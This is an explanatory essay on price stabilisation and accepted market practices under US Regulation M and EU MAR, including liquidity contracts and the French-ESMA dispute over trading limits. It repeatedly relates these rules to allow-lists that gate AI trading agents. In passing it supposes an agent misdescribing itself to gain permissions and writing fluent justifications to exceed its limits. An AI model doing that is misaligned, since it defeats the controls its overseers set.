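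Before bidding, the underwriter must notify the market and tell whoever receives the bid what it is for. In 1996, Nasdaq marked such bids with a symbol on its display. Buyers must also get a document warning that the price may have been supported, and the lead underwriter must keep records of the stabilising for three years.

The limits on starting and changing a bid depend on the bid's history. Suppose a company whose shares already trade sells new ones at $20. The last independent trade was at $19.80, and the lowest ask is $19.85. The underwriter may start bidding at up to $19.80. If independent bids then fall to $19.40, it may leave its own bid at $19.80, whereas a company buying back shares might have to lower its bid. But if the underwriter withdraws the bid and the next independent trade is at $19.45, it generally cannot bid above $19.45 when it returns. A gate therefore needs to record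 whether the bid has stood without interruption. In this example, a software restart that cancelled the bid in the middle of the day would lower the underwriter's maximum bid by 35 cents.

Rule 104 regulates short covering, the purchase of shares to close the syndicate's short position, much more lightly. The underwriter must notify the exchange or other body that oversees the market, but the public isn't told at the time, and the rule sets no price ceiling.

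### The European exemption

In Article 5 of MAR, the European Parliament and Council gave stabilisation the same exemption as buybacks. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1052* (2016) sets out the detailed conditions, which apply to both short covering and other supporting purchases.

For an IPO, the exemption lasts at most 30 calendar days from the start of trading. For a later offering of shares, it runs from the announcement of the final price until 30 days after investors receive their allotments. The purchase price may never exceed the offering price, but the exemption sets no further limit based on independent bids or trades.

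Before the offering, investors must be told who may stabilise the price, when and where, and how large the over-allotment and greenshoe may be, and that the support may never happen and could stop at any time. Details of each trade must be reported to the public and the regulator within seven trading sessions. Within a week of the end of the stabilisation period, the bank or company responsible for disclosure must publish whether any stabilisation took place, the dates and venues, and the price range for each day.

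The greenshoe may not exceed 15% of the original offering, and any naked short may not exceed 5%, so the underwriters in the example could sell at most 12 million shares. Underwriters may over-allot only during the subscription period and at the offering price.

| | US stabilising bid | US short covering | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | At or below the offering price, with further limits on starting and raising the bid | No ceiling in Rule 104 | At or below the offering price |
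| Time | No fixed number of days | No fixed number of days | Usually 30 calendar days |
| Notice of the trading | To the market and the bid's recipient, beforehand | To the exchange or similar body, beforehand | Trade details within seven sessions |
| If the conditions are not met | Illegal | Illegal | Not automatically illegal |

The EU exemption covers purchases, but it does not cover later sales of the same shares or purchases that follow those sales. The Commission considers neither abusive in itself. If an engineer copied only the exemption into an agent's allow-list, the agent could buy shares but would not be allowed to sell them.

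### How underwriters support prices in practice

American underwriters rarely use the stabilising bid. Aggarwal (2000), in *Stabilization Activities by Underwriters after Initial Public Offerings*, studied trading records that the SEC had requested from underwriters for the summer of 1997, and found that the underwriters used short covering instead. In more than half of the IPOs, they covered a short position averaging 10.75% of the offering, in 22 transactions over 16.6 days. In an offering of 10 million shares, that would be about 49,000 shares per transaction. They supported weak offerings more often, covering short positions in the market in 79% of the IPOs that rose by no more than 5% on the first day and in 39% of the others.

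Little seems to have changed since. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act*, which counts 634 offerings subject to Rule 104 in 2025, says that stabilising bids "rarely occur".

In *Amendments to Regulation M* (2004), the SEC suggested that underwriters preferred short covering because it was not subject to the price limits and public notice that apply to stabilising bids. It proposed requiring underwriters to label their covering bids and banning penalty bids, which let the lead underwriter take back a bank's commission if the bank's customers resell too quickly. The current rule contains neither change.

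Another possible explanation is that the American stabilising bid was designed to help underwriters sell an offering, and they now finish selling before trading begins, as *Stabilization Activity in Italian IPOs* (Boreiko and Lombardo, 2009) points out. But the same study gives some reason to think that notice matters too. Italian underwriters stabilised 83 of 141 IPOs between 2000 and 2008, and often bought more shares than they needed to cover a short position. Italian and later EU rules required them to disclose these purchases only afterwards. None of the offerings with available data had a naked short. The comparison is rough, since the countries differ in other ways and an unlabelled purchase is not the same as a public stabilising bid.

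The American experience suggests that if an allow-list includes two actions with much the same effect, a profit-seeking agent will tend to choose the one with fewer conditions. The European approach of applying one price ceiling to both is safer.

### Effects on the price

Stabilisation slows price falls, but it is less clear whether it prevents them. In work surveyed by Jenkinson and Jones, Boehmer and Fishe estimated that a sale to a stabilising bidder moved the price about a fifth as much as an ordinary sale. After an ordinary trade, 90% of the price reaction came within eight trades. With a stabilising bidder it took nineteen, but the price ended up at the same level. If this is right, the support gives sellers a little more time but little other benefit.

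In *Price stabilization in the market for new issues* (1993), Hanley, Kumar and Seguin looked for indirect signs of support in 1,523 Nasdaq IPOs because they could not observe underwriters' purchases. Boreiko and Lombardo summarise the results as showing a temporary effect on prices. Lewellen also had to infer the support, and found no immediate price drop when support for overpriced offerings ended. Aggarwal found that prices fell in the days after support ended and then recovered. A lasting effect may arise because underwriters remove shares from the market when they cover a short position without using the greenshoe, or because they choose to support shares that the market has temporarily undervalued, which would recover anyway.

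The same problem affects the evidence that stabilisation reduces volatility. In a sample of 41 IPOs from the early 1980s, Prabhala and Puri found that the standard deviation of one-day returns was 5% for stabilised offerings and 18% for the others. But reputable underwriters tend to handle less risky companies, and they stabilise more often, as Mazouz, Agyei-Ampomah and colleagues (2012) also found in *Stabilization and the aftermarket prices of initial public offerings*. The raw gap therefore probably overstates the benefit of stabilisation.

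### Licensed manipulation

Jenkinson and Jones call stabilisation "a uniquely legalised form of market manipulation". Shayne and Soderquist, in *Inefficiency in the Market for Initial Public Offerings*, argue that it helps underwriters sell overpriced shares, and that securities law should discourage or eliminate it. Investors who buy in the market while the syndicate is supporting the price are the most likely to lose money. The SEC warned in 2004 that they unknowingly bear the risk of a significant fall when the syndicate's buying stops.

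Regulators reply that short-term investors often sell heavily just after an offering, and that temporary support keeps the market orderly until the selling passes. They rely on the price ceiling and disclosure to limit the harm.

The ceiling is the more convincing protection because it stops underwriters from using stabilisation to push a $20 share to $25 and sell into the rise. But the lead underwriter has considerable influence over the offering price, and the SEC observed that a large short position lets the syndicate set that price more aggressively, because the syndicate can support it later by buying shares. If the shares are worth $17, a ceiling of $20 still allows $3 of overpricing. Short covering has no formal ceiling in the US, although bankers told Jenkinson and Jones that underwriters tend to observe one anyway.

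Disclosure is less useful to investors. American prospectuses generally mention possible stabilisation whether or not the underwriters plan any, so an investor who sees a bid at $19.90 cannot tell whether it comes from the syndicate. Under the EU rules, the investor may find out seven sessions later, but that depends on compliance. In Boreiko and Lombardo's sample, only 13 of the 83 stabilised IPOs had detailed daily data, partly because the Italian reporting form did not clearly require them.

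In 1996, some commenters wanted short covering kept confidential because publicity would make an offering look weak. That defence is awkward, because if support works only while investors don't know about it, it works by misleading them. But support would probably still have some effect under full disclosure, because the underwriters buy shares that other people want to sell.

### One bid from several senders

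Suppose somebody bids $19.90 for 50,000 of the newly listed shares. The offering price was $20, the last independent trade was at $19.90, and the lowest ask is above $19.90. The order message is the same in every row of this table.

| Sender and circumstances | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The stabilising bank, slowing a price fall, with all notices given | Allowed by Rule 104; also within the EU exemption if inside the 30 days |
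| The same bank, without notice to the US market | Illegal under Rule 104 |
| The same bank, on day 40 in the EU | Outside the exemption, so the ordinary manipulation test applies |
| A pension fund that wants the shares | An ordinary purchase |
| A shareholder propping up the price to protect a loan | No exemption; probably manipulation |
| The company, during the US restricted period for the offering | Generally forbidden by Regulation M |

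A gate that checks only price and quantity would have to accept all of these bids or reject them all. To distinguish between them, it must also check who is bidding, in which offering, on which date and after what notice. It should take these facts from records the agent cannot edit, because otherwise an agent could gain the permission by describing itself as the stabilising bank. The permission should apply to one account rather than the whole bank, because the bank may be buying the same shares for clients at the same time.

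Purpose is harder to record, and Regulation M defines stabilising by its purpose. But it defines short covering as buying to reduce a short position, and a program can track the size of that position. If the syndicate is short 1.5 million shares, the gate can subtract each purchase and block further purchases once the short position reaches zero. This would stop the agent from using the account to build up a holding, but not from timing its purchases to influence the price.

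A naked short also complicates the price limit. If the shares rise to $24, the syndicate still has to buy the 500,000 shares that the greenshoe doesn't cover, but a gate limited to the stabilisation conditions would block every purchase above $20. The bank could avoid naked shorts, or add a separate allow-list entry for closing them, preferably one that requires the agent to buy slowly and affect the price as little as possible.

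The bank must also decide what to do with the agent when the stabilisation period ends. An agent trained to keep a new share near $20 has learned to hold a price where the bank wants it, and doing that in most other trading accounts would be manipulation.

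## How the EU accepts a market practice

EU lawmakers wrote the exemptions for buybacks and stabilisation into MAR, so adding another such exemption requires changing the law. Accepted market practices are easier to add because Article 13 leaves the decision to national regulators.

To use the defence, traders have to prove that they followed the practice and had a legitimate reason. In Article 13 as the European Union adopted it in 2014, the defence covers manipulation through trades, orders and similar behaviour, but not insider dealing. An agent that read a company's unpublished results and then traded within every limit could not use the defence against a charge of insider dealing. Acceptance applies only in the country whose regulator granted it, so a practice accepted in Portugal gives no protection in Italy unless the Italian regulator accepts it too.

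### From proposal to acceptance

A regulator has to take seven criteria into account:

- how transparent the practice is to the market
- how well it protects the interplay of supply and demand
- whether it improves liquidity and efficiency
- whether other traders can react to it in time
- whether it creates risks for related markets
- what any past investigation of the practice found
- what kind of market it is, including how many retail investors take part

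Article 13 sets no pass mark and does not rank these criteria, so two regulators could reasonably disagree about the same practice.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/908* (2016) breaks the criteria into more specific questions. Regulators must consider how far the practice includes "an ex ante list of trading conditions", including limits on prices, volumes and positions. They also consider whether it lists situations in which trading stops, such as takeovers and share offerings. Finally, they ask whether the firm that does the trading is supervised, uses separate accounts, keeps its records for at least five years and can decide on trades without instructions from the company that benefits.

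Regulators also look at how the firm is paid. A fixed fee is the simplest case, and variable pay must not encourage behaviour that harms the market. If the firm used a learning agent, the agent's training reward would matter in much the same way as the firm's fee. A firm on a fixed fee could still train its agent to maximise trading profit, so a regulator would probably need to see both the fee and the reward.

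The regulator has to state in its proposal why the practice could be manipulation, because conduct that could never be manipulation doesn't need a defence. As a result, the list leaves out nearly all ordinary trading. For example, a pension fund that buys shares because it wants them is not following an accepted market practice, and has no reason to. If an engineer used the EU's list as an agent's complete allow-list, the agent could follow a few unusual practices but could not trade normally.

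Before proposing a practice, the regulator consults companies, banks, investors, exchanges and other interested groups. It must then notify ESMA and every other national regulator at least three months before the practice takes effect. ESMA has two months to publish an opinion on whether the practice meets the criteria and whether it would threaten confidence in EU markets. If the regulator significantly changes the practice in the meantime, the process stops and it must submit a new notification.

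ESMA's opinion is not binding. A regulator can accept a practice despite a negative opinion, as France did in 2018, but it must publish its full reasons within 24 hours of accepting it. Another national regulator can object that the practice fails the criteria. ESMA then tries to settle the dispute and may impose a decision if the two regulators cannot agree.

Regulators must review each accepted practice at least every two years, and sooner if somebody is punished over it, if they suspect abuse, or if the market changes so much that the practice no longer meets the criteria. When deciding whether to end a practice, they consider, among other factors, whether it has gone unused for a while. Changing a practice's conditions requires the same notification and opinion as accepting a new practice.

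A team that maintains an agent's allow-list could copy much of this. Whoever proposes an entry would have to explain how an agent could abuse it, someone outside the team would review the proposal, and the team would consider removing unused permissions. The reviewer's opinion is a weak check, though, if it isn't binding and the same people propose the entry and make the final decision.

### Liquidity contracts

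The practices regulators have accepted under MAR are all versions of the liquidity contract between a company and a broker. These contracts are mainly useful for shares that trade rarely. An investor who wants to sell such a share may find only a bid far below the last price, or no bid at all.

Ordinary market makers also post orders on both sides of the book, either for their own profit or under a contract with the exchange. Under a liquidity contract, the company starts the trading, sets its timing and duration, and supplies the cash and shares, as ESMA (2021) explained in an opinion on French practice. The company's interests may conflict with investors' interests. A broker that bids too high under a typical liquidity contract loses the company's money rather than its own, as a market maker would, and the company may welcome the higher price.

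ESMA named six main risks:

- The company may have the broker trade at sensitive times, such as around financial results, a share offering, a buyback or a takeover bid.
- The broker may trade more on one side of the book than the other and so move the price.
- The broker may distort prices, for example by posting better prices than independent orders would have produced.
- The broker may come to dominate trading in the share.
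- Other traders may be unable to tell how much of the liquidity is natural and how much the company is paying for.
- The broker may trade more than necessary to earn a larger fee.

Italy allows contracts that make the broker bear the losses, and so give it a reason not to overpay. But ESMA (2020) saw additional risks of manipulation and conflicts of interest in these contracts, because a broker that keeps the trading profits has its own reason to distort the price.

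### The 2017 limits

In April 2017, ESMA published recommended limits for liquidity contracts to keep national practices from diverging. The limits are addressed to regulators, so they affect a broker only once its regulator adopts them. Under these limits, the broker must be a supervised firm and a member of the exchange or other venue where it trades, and it may trade only in the country whose regulator accepted the practice.

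In normal conditions, the broker should have orders on both sides of the book. They need not be the best bid and ask, and the two sides need not match. Buy orders have the same price ceiling as buybacks, and sell orders have a floor at the lower of the last independent trade and the lowest ask.

The limits on volume and resources depend on how liquid the share is:

| Type of share | Trades per day, as a share of average daily volume | Cash and shares committed to the contract |
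|---|---|---|
| Illiquid | 25% | 500% of average daily volume or 1% of the company's shares, up to €1 million |
| Liquid | 15% | 200% of average daily volume, up to €20 million |
| Highly liquid (an optional class) | 5% | 75% of average daily volume, or 100% up to €50 million |

Purchases and sales both count towards the daily limit, so a broker that buys 500 shares and sells 500 has used 1,000 shares of its allowance. Regulators may also allow a flat €20,000 a day, especially for shares so illiquid that 25% of average volume is too little to be useful.

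Many exchanges open and close the day with an auction, which collects orders and then matches them all at one price. The broker may take part, but its orders must not affect the final price. Block trades are generally excluded.

### One illiquid share and one liquid share

Suppose a company has 10 million illiquid shares that cost €5 each, and an average of 4,000 trade a day, worth €20,000. Another company's liquid shares cost €20 each, and an average of 400,000 trade a day, worth €8 million.

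| | Illiquid share | Liquid share |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, purchases plus sales | 1,000 shares (€5,000) | 60,000 shares (€1.2 million) |
| Flat daily alternative | €20,000 | Too small to matter |
| Maximum cash and shares | €100,000 by the volume formula, €500,000 by the 1% formula | €16 million |

If the liquid share were classed as highly liquid instead, the daily limit would be 20,000 shares, and the broker could have €6 million or €8 million to work with, depending on which formula the regulator chose.

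Suppose the last independent trade in the illiquid share was at €5.00, the highest independent bid is €4.80 and the lowest ask is €5.20. The broker may bid up to €5.00 and offer shares at €5.00 or more. It bids for 400 shares at €4.95 and offers 400 at €5.05. The company is paying it to narrow the gap between bid and ask, and these orders cut that gap from 40 cents to 10.

If both orders fill, the broker has used 800 shares of its allowance and has 200 left. A gate should then let it post only 100 shares on each side, because two orders for 200 could both fill and take the day's total to 1,200. Once the allowance runs out, the broker has to leave the market and the gap can widen again. The flat alternative would let the broker trade about €15,000 more, but its trades could then equal the share's entire average daily turnover.

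The volume limit does not require the broker to buy and sell equal amounts. Suppose it starts with €100,000 in cash, bids at the highest permitted price and posts only a small sell order at a high price. If the share price stayed at €5, it could buy 1,000 shares a day for 20 days before the money ran out. It would then hold only 0.2% of the company, but it would have bought a quarter of average daily volume every day for about a month. Under the 1% formula it could continue for 100 days, and ESMA's text does not specify whether the higher or the lower figure applies. In the liquid share, the same strategy would use up the money in about 13 days.

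The Italian regulator, Consob, accepted the country's current practice in *Delibera n. 21318* (2020). Under that practice, purchases should roughly equal sales over the life of the contract, and the broker must close any position as soon as it gets the opportunity. The second requirement is hard to program, but a gate could approximate it by capping the difference between shares bought and shares sold.

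The price limits also have a gap. If the last independent trade was at €5.30 and the lowest ask has since dropped to €5.20, the broker is allowed to bid €5.30, so it can buy at the ask and push the price up. ESMA acknowledged in 2021 that its limits could allow orders to affect the price when the last trade lies outside the current bid and ask.

Another, smaller problem with the wording is that ESMA's limit on buy orders refers to the highest *independent* bid, but its limit on sell orders refers only to the lowest ask. If an engineer copied this literally, the broker's own sell orders could set its price floor. Italy's and Portugal's versions both require the ask to be independent, and ESMA published Portugal's version with its opinion on that practice.

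The auction limit is harder to program because the gate would have to predict whether an order will affect the final price. Consob instead requires the broker to bid below the theoretical price and offer above it. Exchanges show this price during an auction, and it is the price that would result if the auction ended at that moment. A gate can check this easily, but such an order will trade only if the auction price moves towards it, so the rule is safe largely because the orders usually don't trade.

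A broker's own records are not always enough to apply the volume limit. If the company is also running a buyback under the EU exemption, Italy counts the buyback purchases towards the liquidity contract's daily limit, and Portugal suspends the contract until the buyback ends. In either country, the gate needs information about trades the agent did not make and may not be able to see.

### What regulators have accepted and dropped

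The list used to be longer and more varied. MAR replaced a 2003 directive that also let regulators accept market practices. Regulators could keep the practices accepted under that directive only by notifying ESMA and putting them through the new procedure. Consob's consultation paper *Regolamento abusi di mercato* (2018) describes what Italy and several other countries did with their old practices.

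| Country | Practice under the old directive | What happened under MAR |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Liquidity contracts | Accepted; ESMA supported it in 2016 and a revision in 2019 |
| Portugal | Liquidity contracts | Accepted in 2017; revision supported by ESMA in 2022 |
| France | Liquidity contracts for shares | Accepted from January 2019 despite a negative opinion |
| Italy | Liquidity contracts | Accepted in April 2020 |
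| Italy | Share warehouse | Withdrawn in June 2019 |
| Italy | Bond repurchases on preset terms | Withdrawn in June 2019 |
| France | Share warehouse | Dropped |
| France | Liquidity contracts for bonds | Dropped |
| Greece | Share warehouse | Dropped |
| Austria | Off-exchange bond trades | Dropped |
| Netherlands | Liquidity contracts | Dropped |

In a share warehouse, a company buys its own shares and holds them for later use, such as paying for an acquisition or supplying employee share plans. Many Italian companies relied on this practice. MAR's buyback exemption already covers employee plans, but EU lawmakers had chosen not to protect purchases for acquisitions. Members of an ESMA working group argued that a national regulator should not reopen that choice. They added that the practice benefits only the company and takes shares out of the market, making it harder for other investors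 to trade.

The Italian bond practice protected small investors who had bought a company's bonds. If the company's credit worsened, an intermediary would go on buying the bonds at prices that reflected the company's original credit quality, up to a limit of typically 10% to 40% of the issue. Suppose the bonds sold at 100 and their market value has fallen to 90 because the company has become riskier. The intermediary keeps paying about 100 until it reaches the limit, and the price can then drop to 90, so only investors who sell early escape the loss.

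Under this practice, the prospectus set out the terms in advance, the intermediary needed a pricing model that others could check, and the market received a notice when purchases reached 25%, 50%, 75% and further percentages of the limit. These rules were clear enough for a program to follow perfectly. But members of the working group objected that following them almost inevitably meant manipulating the market, because every purchase set a price that didn't match the bond's value and suggested that the company's credit was still good. Consob knew about most of these problems when it accepted the practice in 2012, but decided that helping small investors sell mattered more.

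So when an entry's conditions are precise enough for a machine to check, we have reason to trust that the agent will comply with them, but the conduct they permit can still be harmful.

Removing an entry also affects people who relied on it. Consob proposed continuing the bond practice for bonds already sold, because their buyers had expected the support to last until maturity. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Report on Accepted Market Practices Under the Market Abuse Regulation* (2019), industry complaints after the two withdrawals led Consob to consider reinstating the practices or finding another way to reduce the legal risk of buybacks. In the meantime, companies could still fill a share warehouse, but without the defence.

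### How the list stands

ESMA's *Report to the European Commission on the application of accepted market practices* (2021) counted four national regulators with an accepted practice, those of Spain, Portugal, Italy and France, each with one. The number is probably still four in 2026, but a regulator may have added or ended a practice since the report. Anyone who writes these practices into software should check them against the current list that ESMA must keep on its website.

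All four practices replaced older liquidity-contract practices in the same countries. In the first five years of MAR, regulators used the procedure to renew, revise and remove entries, but not to add a new kind of conduct. A lack of proposals may be part of the reason, since the Commission's regulation bars them from assuming that novel practices are unacceptable.

Two of the accepted practices have hardly any users. ESMA counted two liquidity contracts in Italy and one in Portugal. The Spanish and French practices remained important in their markets despite small declines. Italy had about a dozen contracts in 2018. Consob thought that companies preferred other arrangements, such as buybacks or contracts with specialist market makers, and that its requirement to close positions quickly was stricter than the rules elsewhere.

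ESMA's part of the process is fairly quick. It took 50 days to approve the Portuguese practice in 2017, 58 days to reject each of two French versions, and two months to approve the final Italian text. The full process can take years. Spain had a positive opinion by December 2016, five months after MAR took effect. Portugal accepted its practice in November 2017, and France's applied from January 2019. Italy first notified ESMA in September 2016, consulted the public in 2018, submitted one text in April 2019 and another that November, and adopted the practice in April 2020, three years and seven months after its first notification.

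These delays did little immediate harm because the old practices remained valid while regulators worked on the new ones. A trader with a new idea would have had no accepted practice to rely on, and would have had to wait or trade without the defence.

An accepted market practice can still fail, as Portugal's did. ESMA (2017) noted that the Portuguese practice included all of its recommended conditions and limits. The only contract under the practice began in January 2020 and covered a share listed in both Spain and Portugal. The share counted as highly liquid because of its trading in Spain, so the broker could trade only 5% of average volume. But the limit was based on the much smaller Portuguese volume, and ESMA (2022) reported that it was too low for the broker to provide liquidity in practice. For example, if €100,000 of the shares traded in Portugal on an average day, the broker could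 have traded only €5,000.

Portugal fixed this by adding the flat limit of €20,000 a day. To use it, the broker must first show that the ordinary limit prevents it from providing liquidity, and the regulator looks at the share's trading history before giving permission. In Italy, brokers can use the same €20,000 limit for any illiquid share without asking permission. The Portuguese version is a useful model for an agent's gate because it keeps the strict limit as the default and lets a person approve an exception up to a second limit. ESMA approved the change two and a half years after the contract started, although its own review lasted only 35 days.

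The European Union amended MAR in 2019 so that companies on SME growth markets, which are trading venues for small and medium-sized firms, can use liquidity contracts before their national regulator has accepted the practice. In April 2022, ESMA (2022) agreed to add explicit price limits to the detailed rules for these contracts and to specify when a broker may stop posting orders on both sides of the book.

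The limits for a particular share can also change without any edit to the practice. The French, Italian and Portuguese practices all use the EU's general test of whether a share has a liquid market. The European Commission's *Regolamento delegato (UE) 2026/482* (2026) replaces one part of that test, the value of the shares available to outside investors, with the value of the whole company, to match an earlier change in the law. The Commission wanted the number of liquid shares to stay about the same, but individual shares could still change class. Shares in a company mostly owned by its founding family, for instance, might now count as liquid. In Italy, the daily limit for that company's broker would then drop from 25% of average volume to 15%, and a gate that had stored the old classification would keep approving trades above the new limit.

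## The French dispute over limits

In France, more than 440 companies, or nearly 70% of all those listed, had a liquidity contract in 2021, according to the country's financial markets regulator, the AMF (2021). Few companies in Italy or Portugal use these contracts. The AMF has twice adopted limits for them after a negative opinion from ESMA. The second time, the two regulators drew opposite conclusions from the same trading data.

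### Limits with an opt-out

In February 2018, the AMF sent ESMA a proposal whose volume limits were close to ESMA's own. But for the first two years, brokers could waive the price and volume limits if they recorded a justification, and most companies could waive the limit on the cash and shares they committed. ESMA objected mainly to these waivers in its *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2018). The AMF had set no conditions for using them and no fallback limits, so in theory all of the 400 or so contracts could have run without limits at once. Brokers also didn't have to announce when they used a waiver, so investors would have assumed that the published limits still applied.

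The AMF adopted an amended practice that July, which took effect in January 2019. The new version replaced the open-ended waivers with a second set of limits. A broker that exceeded ESMA's recommended volume had to explain why the extra trading was necessary and did not disrupt the market. The broker could trade up to 50% of average daily volume in illiquid shares and 25% in liquid ones. Above those limits it lost the defence. Price limits also had two levels.

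The AMF inspected five firms that managed about 70% of liquidity contracts. Its *Summary of SPOT inspections on liquidity contracts* (2021) gives the breaches the firms reported between January 2019 and June 2020.

| | Explanation required | Above the absolute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 962 | 52 |
| Price | 727 | 279 |

One firm accounted for 250 of the 279 serious price breaches. Two firms used standard codes such as "Volume justification V1" to explain breaches. The inspectors examined ten breaches closely and found the explanations inadequate in four. At all five firms, a trader could confirm an order that might breach a limit without first giving an explanation. At one firm, traders could change the limits in the order system without telling managers or compliance staff.

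Only one firm blocked every order that could exceed the absolute volume limit. It was presumably the firm that reported no such breaches, but another firm reported only one breach, so five firms are too few to show how much blocking helps. The explanations are a clearer warning against letting an AI agent exceed its limits by giving a reason. An agent could write a fluent, specific explanation for every order, and a reviewer would find a bad explanation harder to spot than "V1".

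### What investors get from paid liquidity

Higher limits are easier to defend if liquidity contracts help investors. Benhami, Demartini and Schwager (2021), in *Retrospective analysis of the impact of liquidity contracts on the French market*, studied this for the AMF with data from December 2019 to May 2020, a period that included the Covid crash. Brokers traded €4.9 billion under the contracts, less than 1% of all trading in the shares concerned. But on a quarter of the days when brokers traded an illiquid share under a contract, those trades made up more than 20% of its turnover.

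The clearest benefit was that investors could see a price. Nearly all illiquid shares with a contract had a price every day, while a quarter of those without a contract had a price on fewer than 37% of days. But some of these prices contained little information. In 79 illiquid shares, the day's price sometimes came from the broker buying a single share from itself. Euronext, the exchange, has a special mechanism for such trades, which would otherwise be a classic sign of manipulation.

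The researchers also estimated what happened when contracts accounted for ten percentage points more of a share's trading. The table shows the change in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The quoted spread is the gap between bid and ask, and the effective spread measures how far trade prices were from the midpoint between them.

| | Quoted spread | Effective spread |
|---|---|---|
| Illiquid shares | −3.7 | +1.0 |
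| Liquid shares | −4.0 | −1.3 |
| Highly liquid shares | −1.4 | No significant change |

For illiquid shares, where contracts should help most, quoted prices were better but investors traded at slightly worse prices, possibly because the better quotes were available only for small quantities. The amount on offer at the best prices was, if anything, slightly lower when contracts were more active. Trades moved prices less, but this benefit faded in illiquid shares during the crisis.

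Benhami and colleagues compared each share with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies. But brokers choose when to trade. If they trade more on calm days, spreads will be narrower on those days even if the brokers have no effect. Some brokers stopped trading under their contracts in March and early April 2020, although companies had officially suspended only two contracts in March.

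The review also says the contracts narrowed quoted spreads in liquid and highly liquid shares during the crisis. Its estimates support this only for liquid shares, where spreads were 1.7 basis points narrower when the broker was active. In highly liquid shares, they were 0.7 basis points wider.

The AMF had told ESMA that liquidity contracts may reduce daily volatility, but the review did not test this and used volatility only to adjust its other estimates. Better support comes from a 2009 study of Swedish shares by Anand, Tanggaard and Weaver. According to the review's summary, they found lower volatility, narrower quoted spreads and more shares on offer after companies signed such contracts. Menkveld and Wang reported in 2013 that market makers appointed by Euronext also improved liquidity in its least traded shares. This evidence makes a reasonably good case for some paid liquidity, but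 it does not show whether a broker should be allowed 25% or 30% of average volume.

### Two readings of 420 breaches

The review checked more than 85,000 daily records against ESMA's volume percentages and found 420 breaches, about 0.5%. They involved €12 million of the €4.9 billion traded. Three-quarters of the breaches were in illiquid shares, and all but 54 stayed within the AMF's higher limits.

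ESMA took these figures as confirmation that its limits were appropriate and did not need to be raised, since two-thirds of the shares had no breaches and nearly all the others had no more than about one a month. The AMF agreed in its published reply that breaches were rare, but said that they happened in unusual markets, particularly when other traders needed extra liquidity. On this view, the limits could stop the broker on the days when investors need it most.

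The review does not report how the extra trading on those days affected prices, so it cannot settle the disagreement. Evidence that the trading gave investors better prices would support the AMF's position, while evidence that it moved the price in the company's favour would support ESMA's.

The count also supports ESMA's limits less than it appears to, because the researchers would probably have found many more breaches if they had applied the limits as ESMA wrote them. Before applying the percentages, they deducted the €20,000 a day that French brokers could already trade in any share without using up their volume limit. ESMA had recommended that amount only as a fallback for illiquid shares. The French exemption covered more than 60% of contract trading in illiquid shares. The review also measured purchases and sales separately, whereas ESMA's limit adds them together.

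### The 2021 limits

In March 2021, the AMF proposed a simpler practice without the explanations. AMF (2021) sets out the adopted version.

| | ESMA's recommendation | France from 2019 | France from July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily volume, illiquid shares | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Daily volume, liquid shares | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Daily volume, highly liquid shares | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Flat daily amount | €20,000, mainly as a fallback | €20,000 for every share | €25,000 for every share |
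| Cash and shares, illiquid | 500% of average daily volume or 1% of the company's shares, up to €1 million | 750% of average daily volume or 1.5% of the company's value, up to €3 million | 1% of the company's value, up to €2 million |
| Cash and shares, liquid | 200% of average daily volume, up to €20 million | 300%, up to €30 million | 300%, up to €20 million |

For highly liquid shares, the broker may have up to 100% of average daily volume, with a maximum of €50 million.

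The new limits were mostly stricter than the ones they replaced, but still looser than ESMA's. The AMF's researchers had simulated how many past breaches different limits would have allowed. Raising the flat amount to €25,000 and the percentage to 30% would have allowed about two-thirds of the breaches in illiquid shares. An engineer might set an agent's limits similarly, by checking how much of its past trading they would permit. This check would show how much the limits restrict the agent, but not whether the permitted trading is safe.

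For many shares, the flat €25,000 matters more than the percentages. An illiquid share might turn over €40,000 a day on average, for example, which is close to the 2019 median for illiquid shares with a contract.

| Rule | Trading allowed per day | As a share of average turnover |
|---|---|---|
| ESMA's 25% limit | €10,000 | 25% |
| ESMA's fallback | €20,000 | 50% |
| France, flat amount only | €25,000 | 62.5% |
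| France, flat amount plus 30% | €37,000 | 92.5% |

The decision doesn't clearly say whether the 30% comes on top of the €25,000. ESMA reads it as additional, and the AMF's researchers had deducted the old exemption before applying the percentages. Because France applies the percentage separately to purchases and sales, the total could reach €49,000, more than the whole market trades on an average day. An engineer would have to choose a reading before programming the limit, and the cautious choice is €25,000.

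The flat amount of €25,000 is larger than the 30% limit for any illiquid share with turnover below about €83,000 a day. More than half of the illiquid shares with a contract are below that level. Most brokers traded far less than €25,000, with a median of about €5,700 per session in illiquid shares, but an agent rewarded for keeping the price up would have a reason to use the full allowance.

The AMF argued that a single flat amount is simpler for firms to monitor and has little effect on shares that trade heavily. Both claims are probably right, but a flat amount gives brokers the most room in the shares whose prices are easiest to move.

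France also sets no explicit limit on the position a broker may build up. If the company in the example is worth €80 million, it could give its broker €800,000, enough to buy €25,000 of its shares a day for 32 trading days. The AMF replied that a contract cannot run for long unless the broker keeps a balance of cash and shares. But 32 days might be long enough for a company that wants to hold up its share price until it has refinanced a loan. The AMF also complained that ESMA had changed its mind, because ESMA had accepted in 2018 that the limits on cash and shares restricted positions well enough.

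### Passive orders only

Outside auctions, the French rules are stricter than ESMA's in one respect, because they let the broker post only passive orders and not aggressive ones, which trade immediately. This rules out buying at the ask, which ESMA's price limits sometimes allow. ESMA acknowledged that the French rule goes further than its own recommendation in preventing a direct effect on the price.

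But a passive order can still breach ESMA's price ceiling. In the earlier example of an illiquid share, ESMA's limit was €5.00 and the lowest ask was €5.20. A French broker could bid €5.19, since that order would wait for a seller. If someone then sold to the broker, the last price would rise by 19 cents. The French decision also forbids orders that cause price movements out of line with the market trend, but this condition is much harder for a program to check than a price ceiling. An engineer could combine the two rules by letting the agent post only passive orders within ESMA's price limits.

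The passive rule is easier to enforce afterwards. The AMF's researchers could classify past orders as passive or aggressive, but could not tell exactly which ones had broken the old price limits, because they would have had to reconstruct the order book at the moment of each order. They could only establish that orders priced between the bid and the ask made up about 27% of contract trading. A gate could simply record the best independent prices each time it approved an order, but it could not guarantee that the order would be passive, because the market can move before the order reaches the exchange.

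### "Exceptional care" in auctions

The passive rule does not apply in auctions, because all orders match at one price and none is passive or aggressive. The draft that ESMA reviewed instead required brokers to act "with exceptional care" and not to "significantly impact" the auction price. The adopted decision requires "best efforts" to avoid orders whose price and size would have a significant impact, but neither version defines "significant".

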